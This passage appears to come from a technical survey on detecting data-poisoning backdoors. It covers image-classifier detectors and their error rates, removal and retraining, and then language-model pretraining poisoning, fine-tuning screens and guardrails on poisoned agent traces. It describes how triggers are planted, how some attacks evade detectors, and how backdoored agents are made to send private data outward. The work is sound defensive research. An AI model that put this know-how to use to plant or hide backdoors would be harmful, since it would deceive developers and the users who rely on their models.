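The size of a cluster is only an indirect sign of poison. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, replace it with a test of whether the cluster's features can make the model misclassify other images. Their method, CCA-UD, works on each class in turn:

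1. Compute the feature vector of every sample in the class and reduce the vectors to two dimensions.
2. Group them with DBSCAN and flag the few samples that belong to no cluster.
3. For each cluster, compute its centroid, meaning its average vector in the full feature space.
4. Subtract the average vector of the verified clean samples in that class. The difference is $\beta$.
5. Add $\beta$ to the features of verified clean samples from the other classes, and run the model's final layers on the result.
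6. Flag the whole cluster if enough of those samples are now classified as the class under inspection.

If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of sample $x$, $F$ the final part of the model and $V_{-c}$ the verified clean samples outside class $c$, the score of a cluster is

$$\mathrm{MR}=\frac{1}{|V_{-c}|}\sum_{x\in V_{-c}}\mathbf{1}\{F(\max(h(x)+\beta,0))=c\}.$$

The maximum sets negative features to zero, as the network does. Suppose one cluster in the airplane class consists of frogs and trucks patched with a white square. Its $\beta$ contains the model's representation of the square, so adding $\beta$ to the features of a clean horse should produce the prediction "airplane". A cluster of genuine airplanes on a runway should be close to the average airplane, so its $\beta$ would be small and have little effect on the horse.

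The test doesn't depend on cluster size, so it can in principle identify poison even when most of the class is poisoned. Guo and colleagues tested contamination of up to 55% on images of digits, traffic signs, clothing and faces, and on CIFAR-10. They report that in every setting, CCA-UD outperformed the four detectors they compared it with. They counted only attacks with a success rate above 90%, which favours a test that relies on a strong backdoor.

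Guo and colleagues also tested how well thresholds transfer by setting each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of a verified clean set, then applying it to the training data. The false positive rate stayed near 5% for CCA-UD, SCAn and Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual correlations between features. For activation clustering, the rate was often lower and sometimes zero, but the method missed many poisoned samples. They found no single threshold for activation clustering that worked well in all cases.

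Part of the reason may be that the rule flags or clears each cluster as a whole. Raising the limit slightly can add an entire cluster to the flagged set, so the defender can't adjust the error rate smoothly. The way k-means divides a few clean images may also be a poor predictor of how it divides thousands.

CCA-UD still flags whole clusters, and it needs verified clean samples of every class. If the clean airplane samples were all airliners, adding the features of genuine biplanes to a bird could push the prediction towards "airplane" without any backdoor. The biplane cluster might then have a large $\beta$, and the defender would lose every biplane in it.

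### A threshold with a stated error rate

*RPP* proposes randomized probability perturbation, a method that scores each sample separately. It is designed for imbalanced data, where estimates based on classes or clusters become unreliable. For example, a dataset with 5,000 images in its largest class might have only 50 in its smallest, which is very few for estimating a covariance or finding a cluster.

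The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image several times and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If $P(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities for image $x$, and $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_J$ are the noise samples, the score is

$$\Delta(x)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_k\left|P_k(x)-P_k(x+\epsilon_j)\right|.$$

The main experiments use three noise samples per image. A backdoor often still works under noise, so the prediction for a patched frog image should stay near "airplane" and its score should be low. Noise disrupts ordinary features more easily, so clean images get higher scores.

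The defender sets the threshold using conformal prediction, which controls error rates with few assumptions about how scores are distributed. The defender computes $\Delta$ for $n$ verified clean images and chooses a target error rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the $\lceil\alpha(n+1)\rceil$-th lowest score, and the defender flags every sample at or below it.

With 100 clean images and $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. If a clean training image comes from the same distribution as those 100, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of a false alarm is then 6/101, or 5.9%, which is within the published bound of

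$$\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This approach does not require an estimate of the poisoning rate, but it can't guarantee a very low FPR with a small clean set. Even flagging only images that score no higher than the lowest-scoring of the 100 clean images would give an expected FPR of about 1%, and lowering that to 0.1% would take at least 999 clean images. In the base-rate example, an FPR of 5.9% would mean about 59,000 false alarms.

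The measured FPR was often well above the bound. With these settings, the FPR against BadNets was between 5.9% and 29.6% on balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, and between 11.6% and 24.6% on ImageNet10, a ten-class collection. Chance variation in the choice of 100 clean images can't explain this, because it would usually shift the rate by only two or three points.

A more likely reason is that the preliminary model was trained on the clean training images but not on the calibration images, so noise may affect its predictions for the two groups differently. A mismatch in class proportions would add to the problem. The defender is supposed to resample the clean set to match the suspect data, but poisoned labels can distort the proportions the defender sees.

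#### The detection guarantee and its assumptions

*RPP* also claims to certify that it will detect triggers above a certain size. Let $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ be the size of the trigger, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The stated condition is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\ge\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\right].$$

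Here $p$ is the model's probability of the target class for the triggered image, and $\bar p_t$ is an upper bound on the chance that the model gives the target class for a noisy copy without the trigger. $\zeta$ is an upper bound on the poisoned image's own score, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For example, with $\sigma=1$, $p=0.99$, $\bar p_t=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.5$, the required size is 1.26. A nine-pixel square that changes each colour value by half of its range has a size of about 2.6, which is more than required.

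Size alone can't guarantee detection. If a model recognises a trigger only when almost every pixel is exact, noise would destroy a trigger of any size and change the prediction, so the image would get a high score and pass as clean. The condition can rule this case out only through $\zeta$, which a defender doesn't know. The researchers replace $\zeta$ with the threshold from the clean images. The proof's bounds then imply that a detected trigger must be at least the stated size, but not that every trigger of that size will be detected.

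A defender also can't check the condition on real data, because it depends on the trigger and on the same image without the trigger. The guarantee also assumes that noise lowers the target-class probability of a triggered image and that the preliminary model has learned the backdoor. The wider threat model excludes both poison in the calibration set and attacks with several triggers or target classes. The certificate is therefore best read as describing when the method should work, and the experiments are the main evidence that it does.

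#### Results on imbalanced data

The experiments shrank nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the attacker relabelled images from those nine as the largest class. The table compares RPP with confusion training when the largest class was 2 times and 100 times the size of the small ones.

| Attack | RPP, ratio 2: TPR / FPR | RPP, ratio 100: TPR / FPR | Confusion training, ratio 2: TPR / FPR | Confusion training, ratio 100: TPR / FPR |
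|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.7% / 3.2% | 100% / 9.2% | 75.1% / 12.6% | 0% / 14.0% |
| Blend | 89.5% / 9.3% | 79.9% / 16.3% | 84.3% / 10.2% | 0% / 4.4% |
| WaNet | 90.6% / 8.8% | 70.3% / 24.9% | 92.5% / 15.7% | 21.6% / 5.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 86.7% / 11.2% | 69.2% / 15.4% | 77.2% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 9.3% |
| Narcissus | 95.6% / 16.9% | 67.4% / 18.7% | 10.6% / 16.3% | 0% / 9.3% |

RPP degrades much less than confusion training as the imbalance grows. At a ratio of 100, it had the highest TPR of the 13 detectors tested on eight of the ten attacks. But only its BadNets result would meet the 2023 benchmark's 80% standard, and its false positive rate was above 10% on seven of the ten attacks.

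The researchers also tested two attacks designed to evade RPP on CIFAR-10. One used a smaller trigger but poisoned 10% of the data to keep the attack success rate above 90%. RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned images when the classes were balanced but only 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200. The other attack added noise to some triggered images and kept their original labels, so that the model's predictions for triggered images would be less stable. RPP's true positive rate fell from 90.0% on balanced data to 59.7% at a ratio of 200, where it also flagged 26.4% of the clean images.

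## Removing flagged samples and testing the retrained model

After a detector flags suspicious samples, the defender can delete them, quarantine them for review, correct their labels, or make an already trained model unlearn them. Some of these options don't work against clean-label poison, and some do harm when many of the flags are wrong.

### Choosing what to do with a flag

Deleting flagged samples works against both dirty-label and clean-label poison, because a model can't learn from an image that has been removed. The main drawback is that some clean images are deleted too, but a large dataset often has enough left to train an accurate model. When Qi and colleagues ran confusion training with only 250 verified clean images, it discarded over a fifth of CIFAR-10 in the worst case, yet the retrained model was still 91.7% accurate.

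Removing flagged samples can strengthen a backdoor if the detector catches cover samples but misses the poison, because cover samples weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) presents a clean-label attack that exploits this effect. Its backdoor stays dormant until the model's owner removes certain camouflage samples.

Quarantine suits detectors with low precision because the defender can restore wrongly flagged images later. This works only if reviewers check more than the labels, since every clean-label poison has a correct label and would otherwise return to the training set. It is safer to keep an image out until there is a positive reason to trust it, such as a matching copy from a reliable source.

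Relabelling can work better than deletion against dirty-label poison. Suppose a detector finds 491 of the running example's 500 poisoned images. Deleting them leaves nine images with the square, all labelled "airplane". Restoring their original labels instead leaves 491 images with the square in other classes and only nine in "airplane", which should weaken the backdoor further. Relabelling only some of the poison may not be enough, though. Adap-Patch includes one correctly labelled cover sample for every poisoned image, and its ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 100%.

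The new labels must come from a person or a model that the suspect data hasn't influenced, because the poisoned model would predict "airplane" again. Relabelling doesn't help against a clean-label attack, because the poisoned samples already have the correct label.

### Unlearning without retraining

Unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights to remove the influence of particular samples, usually with less computation than retraining. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested several methods on an attack much like the running example, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They gave each method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, chosen at random.

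One method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the backdoor using only 50 of the 500 images. It compares how strongly each weight affects the loss on the identified images and on the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. A few weights had much higher ratios than the others, which suggests that the model stored the link between trigger and label in them. But the method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 points. *Potion* (2024) reports that a later method lowered accuracy by 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for dampening in the same tests.

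In Goel and colleagues' experiments, every image in the identified set was poisoned. Detectors also flag clean images, and unlearning those can damage the model. Qi and colleagues ran anti-backdoor learning on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, without poisoning it. The method isolated 0.5% of the data, or about 196 images, and trained the model to unlearn them. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 84.0%, although the method's unusual training procedure may have caused part of the loss. Confusion training wrongly deleted about 1,300 images from the same dataset, but accuracy fell only to 96.3%.

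*MUBox* (2025) found that even when the poison was correctly identified, the success of unlearning varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. Some methods also push the model away from the supplied label, which makes sense for a frog labelled "airplane" but not for clean-label poison, such as a real airplane with a patch, because its label is correct. Unlearning is therefore best suited to confirmed poison in a model that is too expensive to retrain.

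### How a backdoor survives a high TPR

Retraining removes a backdoor only if too few poisoned images remain for the model to relearn it. In Goel and colleagues' attack, retraining brought no improvement when the defender had identified less than 80% of the poisoned images, so slightly more than 100 remaining ones were enough to preserve the backdoor.

In the 2023 benchmark, a much smaller number of poisoned images was enough. The Blend attack on GTSRB poisoned 1% of the training images, or about 392 traffic signs. The table gives averages over three runs, with the number of remaining poisoned images calculated from the true positive rate (TPR).

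| Detector | TPR | Poisoned images left | FPR | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 392 | n/a | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Activation clustering | 95.6% | 17 | 8.9% | 71.8% | 94.9% |
| SCAn | 95.5% | 18 | 2.3% | 37.0% | 96.2% |
| SPECTRE | 98.7% | 5 | 8.1% | 14.6% | 95.3% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 0 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 96.2% |

After activation clustering, poisoned images made up only about 0.05% of the remaining data, but the backdoor still worked on most triggered images. Accuracy was not a reliable sign of whether the backdoor remained. It was 96.2% after both SCAn and confusion training, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 37.0% after SCAn and 1.4% after confusion training. Activation clustering and SPECTRE reduced accuracy more, by 1.6 and 1.2 points, and still left more of the backdoor than confusion training did.

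Activation clustering and SCAn left almost the same number of poisoned images, but the ASRs after retraining differ by 35 points. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the ASR after SCAn had a standard deviation of 18 points. The two detectors may also have missed different images, some with a clearer trigger than others. Activation clustering also deleted nearly four times as many clean images, and if many came from the target class, the remaining poison made up a larger share of that class. The published averages aren't enough to tell how much each of these factors contributed.

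How much missed samples matter also depends on the type of attack. On CIFAR-10, SCAn caught 87.7% of WaNet's warped images and left about 308, but the ASR after retraining was only 2.0%. WaNet needs a poisoning rate of about 2% to work on this dataset, and the remaining images were only about 0.6% of the training data.

A small increase in the number of missed images can greatly raise the ASR after retraining. With Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE left about 33 poisoned images and the ASR fell to 1.1%, while the frequency scan left about 52 and the ASR stayed at 98.5%. SPECTRE's TPR of 77.8% was below the benchmark's 80% standard for detection, even though retraining removed the backdoor.

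The opposite mismatch, a TPR above 80% with an ASR still above 20%, occurred in only five cases across the eight detectors Qi and colleagues tested. All five were Blend attacks, four of them on GTSRB. Qi and colleagues count a defence as successful if it brings the ASR below 20%, so a high TPR usually meant a successful defence in this benchmark. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether it is one of the exceptions.

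The ASR also depends on which network the defender retrains, because a larger one might learn a backdoor from fewer examples. In Qi and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, confusion training left about 65 patched images in the dataset, but the ASR was 0% for both ResNet18 and a vision transformer with about 150 million parameters.

### Testing without the attacker's trigger

Researchers measured all these ASRs using triggers they had planted themselves, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat the measurement. Running the same detector again on the cleaned data is a poor substitute because it may miss the same poisoned images again.

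A defender can plant known triggers in a copy of the dataset and run the whole pipeline on that copy, as Tamang's aegis-scan does. The detector's recall is the share of altered images it flags. After retraining, the defender can measure the ASR by stamping the planted triggers on test images. The results show how well the pipeline handles those triggers on this dataset, with this encoder and these thresholds.

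A detector's result on one trigger may not apply to others. A defender who planted only BadNets patches in CIFAR-10 would have measured a recall of 100% for activation clustering. The same detector found none of the clean-label (CL) images, which also have a patch but keep their correct labels. After retraining, that backdoor still worked on 97.9% of triggered images. A useful test therefore includes patches, blended pictures, warps and clean-label attacks, at poisoning rates down to the lowest that still plants a backdoor.

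Finding all 100 planted images may be weak evidence of high recall if the detector uses clustering. Clustering methods often flag a whole group or none of it, so the 100 images may provide little more evidence than a single observation. If the detector judged each image independently, the defender could be 95% confident that recall was at least 97%, because a detector with lower recall would find all 100 less than 5% of the time. Repeating the test with different classes and random seeds provides more evidence than planting more images in a single run.

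Planted triggers can also show how many misses are tolerable. The defender trains models with 5, 10, 20 and 50 planted images and notes where the ASR begins to rise. If a backdoor needs at least $m$ images and the pipeline has recall $t$, cleaning should on average stop an attack with fewer than

$$\frac{m}{1-t}$$

poisoned images. With $m$ at 20 and recall at 95%, the limit is 400. This is only a rough guide, because recall can change with the poisoning rate and the missed images may be unusually effective ones.

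The defender must not release any model trained on the copy, since it may have learned the planted backdoor. Planted images can also distort the test if they share a target class with a real attack, because they increase the proportion of poisoned images in that class.

### Recovering a trigger from suspicious images

If an attacker used the same trigger on every poisoned image, the defender may be able to recover it from the flagged samples and use it to test the retrained model. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, propose a method, VBD, that does this without a verified clean set. It has seven stages:

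1. Train a very small network on the suspect data. It should learn a simple trigger but classify ordinary images poorly. For each class, select the 20 correctly classified images with the highest confidence.
2. Find the pixel that most affects the network's decision on those 20 images. Compare its influence there with its influence on the class's lowest-scoring images, and treat the class as suspicious if a statistical test finds a difference at the 1% level.
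3. In each suspicious class, keep the pixels that strongly affect the decision and also vary little among the 20 images. Their average colours form the candidate trigger.
4. Stamp the candidate on images from other classes and discard it if the small network rarely predicts the suspicious class.
5. Train a classifier to recognise the candidate, using images with and without it at different levels of opacity.
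6. Run that classifier on the training set and flag the images in which it detects the trigger.
7. Retrain from scratch without the flagged images, or fine-tune the poisoned model.

The third stage relies on the trigger being constant while the pictures behind it change. Where an attacker blends a trigger pixel $p$ into an image pixel $x$ with opacity $\alpha$, the new value is $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha p$. Since $p$ is the same in every poisoned image, the variance across those images is

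$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x).$$

An opaque white square has no variance. At 50% opacity, 25% of the original variance remains, and at 10% opacity, 81% remains, so a faint trigger is much harder to separate from the picture behind it.

Aseervatham and colleagues ran 80 experiments, each repeated five times, and compared VBD with SCAn, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and AGPD, a detector that needs a small clean set. The table shows average F1 scores in per cent. Scores for blended triggers are averages over opacities of 10%, 20% and 50%.

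| Attack | Dataset | VBD | SCAn | AGPD | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target class, opaque trigger | CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 81.0 |
| One target class, opaque trigger | Tiny ImageNet | 99.0 | 97.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 |
| One target class, blended trigger | CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 90.4 | 76.5 |
| One target class, blended trigger | Tiny ImageNet | 91.6 | 84.2 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| Every class a target, opaque triggers | CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 0 | 84.9 | 55.8 |
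| Every class a target, opaque triggers | Tiny ImageNet | 66.5 | 0 | 33.9 | 43.5 |
| Every class a target, blended triggers | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 0.5 | 76.8 | 37.1 |
| Every class a target, blended triggers | Tiny ImageNet | 17.2 | 0 | 28.3 | 16.3 |

VBD did best overall, but SCAn was about as good on CIFAR-10 when the attack had a single target class. VBD's advantage was largest when every class was a target, because SCAn then failed almost completely. Faint triggers were the most difficult. When every Tiny ImageNet class was a target, VBD scored 42.6% on triggers at 50% opacity and zero at 10%.

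All the experiments poisoned 10% of the data. With a single target class, poisoned images would make up about half of that class in CIFAR-10 and about 95% of it in Tiny ImageNet. The 20 images with the highest confidence are then very likely to be poisoned, which makes the trigger easier to recover. At the 0.3% rate common in the 2023 benchmark, that first selection could include many clean images.

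The paper also doesn't report ASR or accuracy after retraining. With 5,000 poisoned images, an F1 score of 99.3% could mean that the detector missed about 70, and the GTSRB results show that far fewer can preserve a backdoor if they stay in the training set.

A defender learns the most from a recovered trigger by testing it on two models, one trained before cleaning and one after. If the pattern makes the first model predict "airplane" for frogs and trucks but has no such effect on the second, the cleaning probably removed that backdoor. Testing only the second model and seeing no effect proves little, because the recovered copy of the trigger may be poor. For example, Aseervatham and colleagues could not fully recover the colours of a half-transparent square.

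Other methods look for a trigger in the model itself, including a Microsoft scanner for language models. Neural Cleanse, an older method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model predict each class and flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. It then uses that pattern to make the model unlearn the backdoor. In Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, this lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 1.0% for BadNets, but only from 93.9% to 90.8% for WaNet. Abbasi and colleagues likewise conclude that trigger recovery works on many reusable patches but struggles with sample-specific triggers. Failing to find a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean.

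### Deciding whether to release the model

The benchmark reports only accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) and doesn't propose a rule for deciding whether to release a model. A defender can base one on these tests by setting the acceptable recall, ASR and loss of accuracy before seeing the results.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The pipeline meets its limits on every kind of planted trigger, no suspicious pattern emerges and accuracy holds up | Release the model, with a record of the triggers and poisoning rates tested |
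| A recovered trigger works before cleaning but not after | Review the affected class and source with a second detector that uses different evidence, and release only if it finds nothing more |
| Flags concentrate in one class or source, but no pattern explains them | Quarantine the samples and hold the release for review |
| A recovered trigger still works after retraining | Return to scoring and search the remaining data for that pattern |
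| The detector misses one kind of planted trigger | Return to the choice of features and add a detector suited to that trigger |
| Many verified clean samples are flagged, or accuracy falls too far | Return to the flagging rule |

Passing the first row means the pipeline would probably have stopped attacks similar to the planted ones, but it doesn't rule out a different kind of trigger.

Whenever the data changes, the defender has to rerun the pipeline on the combined dataset as well as on the new samples. Two batches might each contain ten missed poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor separately but enough together. A new encoder also requires a new run, because it changes the features and makes the old thresholds and recall figures unreliable. If only the final network changes, the defender can keep the cleaned dataset but must repeat the tests on the retrained model.

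Someone may also discover a real trigger after release. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes how to trace a backdoor to the responsible training samples from as little as one affected test example. Once the trigger is known, the defender can stamp it on clean test images and measure the attack success rate directly.

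## Detecting poisoned text and code in language-model training data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text, most of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. An attacker can plant a backdoor at either stage, but detectors built for image classifiers are especially hard to apply to pretraining data.

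### What fails to carry over from images

The outlier and clustering methods work on one class at a time, but a web page has no class label. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes the same limit in a filter that removes words strongly correlated with one label. That filter works only for text classification. Grouping pages by topic is a poor substitute for class labels because an attacker can put the trigger in pages on many topics.

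A language model's outputs are also open-ended. If an image classifier has ten classes, a defender can check each one as a possible target. A language model might respond to a trigger with gibberish, insecure code or private data, and nobody can list every possibility in advance.

Many detectors also need a trial model trained on the suspect data. For CIFAR-10, training one takes little more than an hour on one graphics card. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. If developers use 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 470 times as much as one with 600 million.

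Telltale flags samples by the shape of their loss curves and needs no class labels. But it records each sample's loss over many epochs, and pretraining often uses a document only once, which leaves no curve to analyse.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest pretraining poisoning experiments at the time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and repeated each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models.

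The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To measure the effect, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without it. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w)=\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

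A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers treated an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but the backdoor was about as effective in both.

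Other experiments in the same study found that the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data. In one, the researchers continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

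The models trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters and learned one simple behaviour, so 250 documents may not be enough to poison larger models or plant more complex backdoors. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but the backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

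### Precision at web scale

A fixed number of poisoned documents becomes harder to find as the dataset grows. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector has an FPR of 0.1%. It wrongly flags about 100,000 clean documents. Even if it catches all the poison, its precision is only

$$\frac{250}{250+100{,}000}\approx 0.25\%.$$

This is a more extreme form of the base-rate problem described earlier. For half of the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be 0.00025%, or one false flag per 400,000 clean documents. If the corpus grew tenfold and the attacker still needed only 250 documents, precision would fall by about a factor of ten.

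Reading 100,000 flagged documents at one minute each would take about 1,670 hours, but deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the corpus. For a developer who deletes them, recall matters more than precision. In the gibberish experiment, poisoning failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, so a filter would need to catch at least 60% of the 250 to bring the number down to a level known to fail. If the attacker published 2,500 documents, the filter would need to catch 96%.

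Small trial models are also of limited use because the number of poisoned documents matters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 600-million-parameter model would train on 12 billion tokens, or 4.6% of the 260 billion used for the 13-billion-parameter model. A random sample of that size would contain about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, probably too few to plant the backdoor.

A defender could instead train the small model on the whole corpus, using about 4.6% of the compute needed to train the large one. The small model would then see all 250 poisoned documents, but it would be training on about 22 times the normal amount of text for its size, and Souly and colleagues tested only up to twice the normal amount. The small model also might not learn every backdoor that a larger one can.

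### Perplexity and rare phrases

A defender can use perplexity to screen text before training. A trusted language model scores each passage, and the defender removes those that are unusually hard to predict. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment should be easy to catch because random tokens are nearly impossible to predict. Scoring short passages works better than scoring whole documents, since a fluent opening can lower a document's average perplexity.

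However, many backdoors don't need gibberish. An example that teaches a model to switch languages or write insecure code can be fluent apart from the trigger. Clean passages such as tables, lists of names and code may also have high perplexity, which would add false positives.

ONION, a method from 2021, looks for words that make a sentence less fluent. It removes each word $w_i$ in turn and measures the change in perplexity:

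$$f_i=\mathrm{PPL}(w)-\mathrm{PPL}(w\text{ without }w_i).$$

A large positive value suggests that the word doesn't belong. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning the model on four question-answering datasets with four attacks. ONION reduced the attack success rate below 20% in only four of the 16 combinations and lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 points. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the attack still worked at least 92.6% of the time on every dataset. ONION is designed to clean prompts for a finished model, so this wasn't a direct test of training-data screening. But ONION would have the same difficulty with training data, because a writing style has no single odd word to remove.

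Counting phrases has a similar limitation. A trigger that appears in 250 documents and almost nowhere else might stand out, but so do product codes, usernames and notices copied across one website. The count would be more informative if the defender also checked whether the phrase always came before the same unusual kind of text.

Ordinary quality filters may already remove some poisoned pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a way to measure whether text injected into web pages survives crawling, extraction and filtering. A developer could use the same approach to measure how much planted text a new filter misses.

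*TraceGuard* (2026) uses public image and text encoders to filter image-text pairs before training. Since the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, the method sets the number of samples to remove based on the corpus itself. It doesn't transfer directly to plain text from web pages, which has no accompanying image to encode.

### Gradients and clustering in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are easier to screen because they are smaller and each sample usually pairs a prompt with a response. The defender can also start from a pre-trained model instead of training one from scratch. CUBE trains a small encoder on the suspect samples and clusters the features it produces. GraCeFul clusters gradients, which describe how training on each sample would change the model's weights.

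Zhao and colleagues' own method, GradSentry, scores each gradient separately instead of clustering them. It uses only the gradient of the model's output layer, which turns its internal features into scores for possible next tokens. GradSentry takes one-eighth of that matrix's rows and one-eighth of its columns, then computes the 16 largest singular values. These values, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$, measure the gradient's strength along different directions. With $p_j=\sigma_j/\sum_l\sigma_l$, the score is

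$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\ln p_j.$$

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and near 1 when all 16 have similar strength. GradSentry looks for separate low-scoring and high-scoring groups in the dataset and sets its threshold in the gap between them, or at a default of 0.7 if there is no clear gap. It flags the samples that score above the threshold.

The table gives the range of results over four attacks on each dataset, with 10% of the samples poisoned.

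| Dataset | CUBE: recall / F1 | GraCeFul: recall / F1 | GradSentry: recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 49–53% | 89–90% / 94–95% | 100% / 70–73% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 37–40% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.8–99.9% |
| CoQA | 98–100% / 31–50% | 99–100% / 99.5–100% | 100% / 99.6–99.7% |
| NQ | 100% / 35–71% | 98–100% / 99–100% | 100% / 97–98% |

GradSentry caught all the poison, but on WebQA only about 54% to 58% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. GraCeFul missed around a tenth of the WebQA poison, yet the attack success rate after fine-tuning was still 0%. GradSentry's advantage was larger when poison made up more than half of the dataset, where its average F1 was 98.8% and both clustering methods fell to 50% or below.

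Zhao and colleagues suggest that a poisoned sample has a more dispersed gradient because it has to teach the model both the normal task and the backdoor. Answer length may offer a simpler explanation. They show that the output-layer gradient is a sum with one term for each predicted token:

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top.$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution, $e_{y_t}$ represents the correct token and $h_t$ is the model's feature vector at that position. If the training loss covers only the answer, a one-token answer produces a gradient with only one direction and a score of 0, while a longer answer can produce more directions and a score above 0. All four attacks added the same invitation to click a link, which made the poisoned answers longer. Comparing them with clean answers of the same length would help show whether GradSentry detects the backdoor or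 mainly the extra text.

The results also provide little support for using GradSentry on pretraining data. Even its best result in the table implies an FPR of about 0.02%, or about 22,000 false flags in 100 million documents. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 1%, which is 4,000 times the rate in the web-scale example. At the reported 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, scoring 100 million samples would take 23 to 58 days on one processor, and longer for full-length documents. A large developer could spread that work over many processors, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than the lack of evidence. Zhao and colleagues say that pretraining needs further study.

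### Testing text with perturbations

A defender could adapt STRIP, the perturbation test described earlier, by replacing some words in each training prompt and generating new responses. But the defender would first need a model that had learned the backdoor, so the test can't screen a corpus before pretraining.

The test also needs a new way to compare responses, because STRIP measures uncertainty over a fixed set of classes, while a language model can give the same answer in different words. A backdoor that always produces one sentence should be fairly easy to recognise, but one that makes code slightly less secure would be much harder, because both the code and the flaw could change with each prompt.

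### Guardrail models on agent data

Another option is to ask a language model to judge each training sample. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this on training data for AI agents, which are language models that browse websites or use software tools. The data consists of traces, which record what an agent observed and did. In the poisoned traces, a trigger led the agent to send private information to an outside server.

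The researchers tested four off-the-shelf guardrail models designed to identify harmful content. They used web-browsing data for WebArena and customer-service data for τ-Bench, two common tests of agents. In the direct attack, the attacker supplied poisoned traces to the developer. In the indirect attack, the attacker controlled part of the environment in which another agent collected the traces. The table gives the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) for each case.

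| Guardrail | WebArena, direct | τ-Bench, direct | WebArena, indirect | τ-Bench, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
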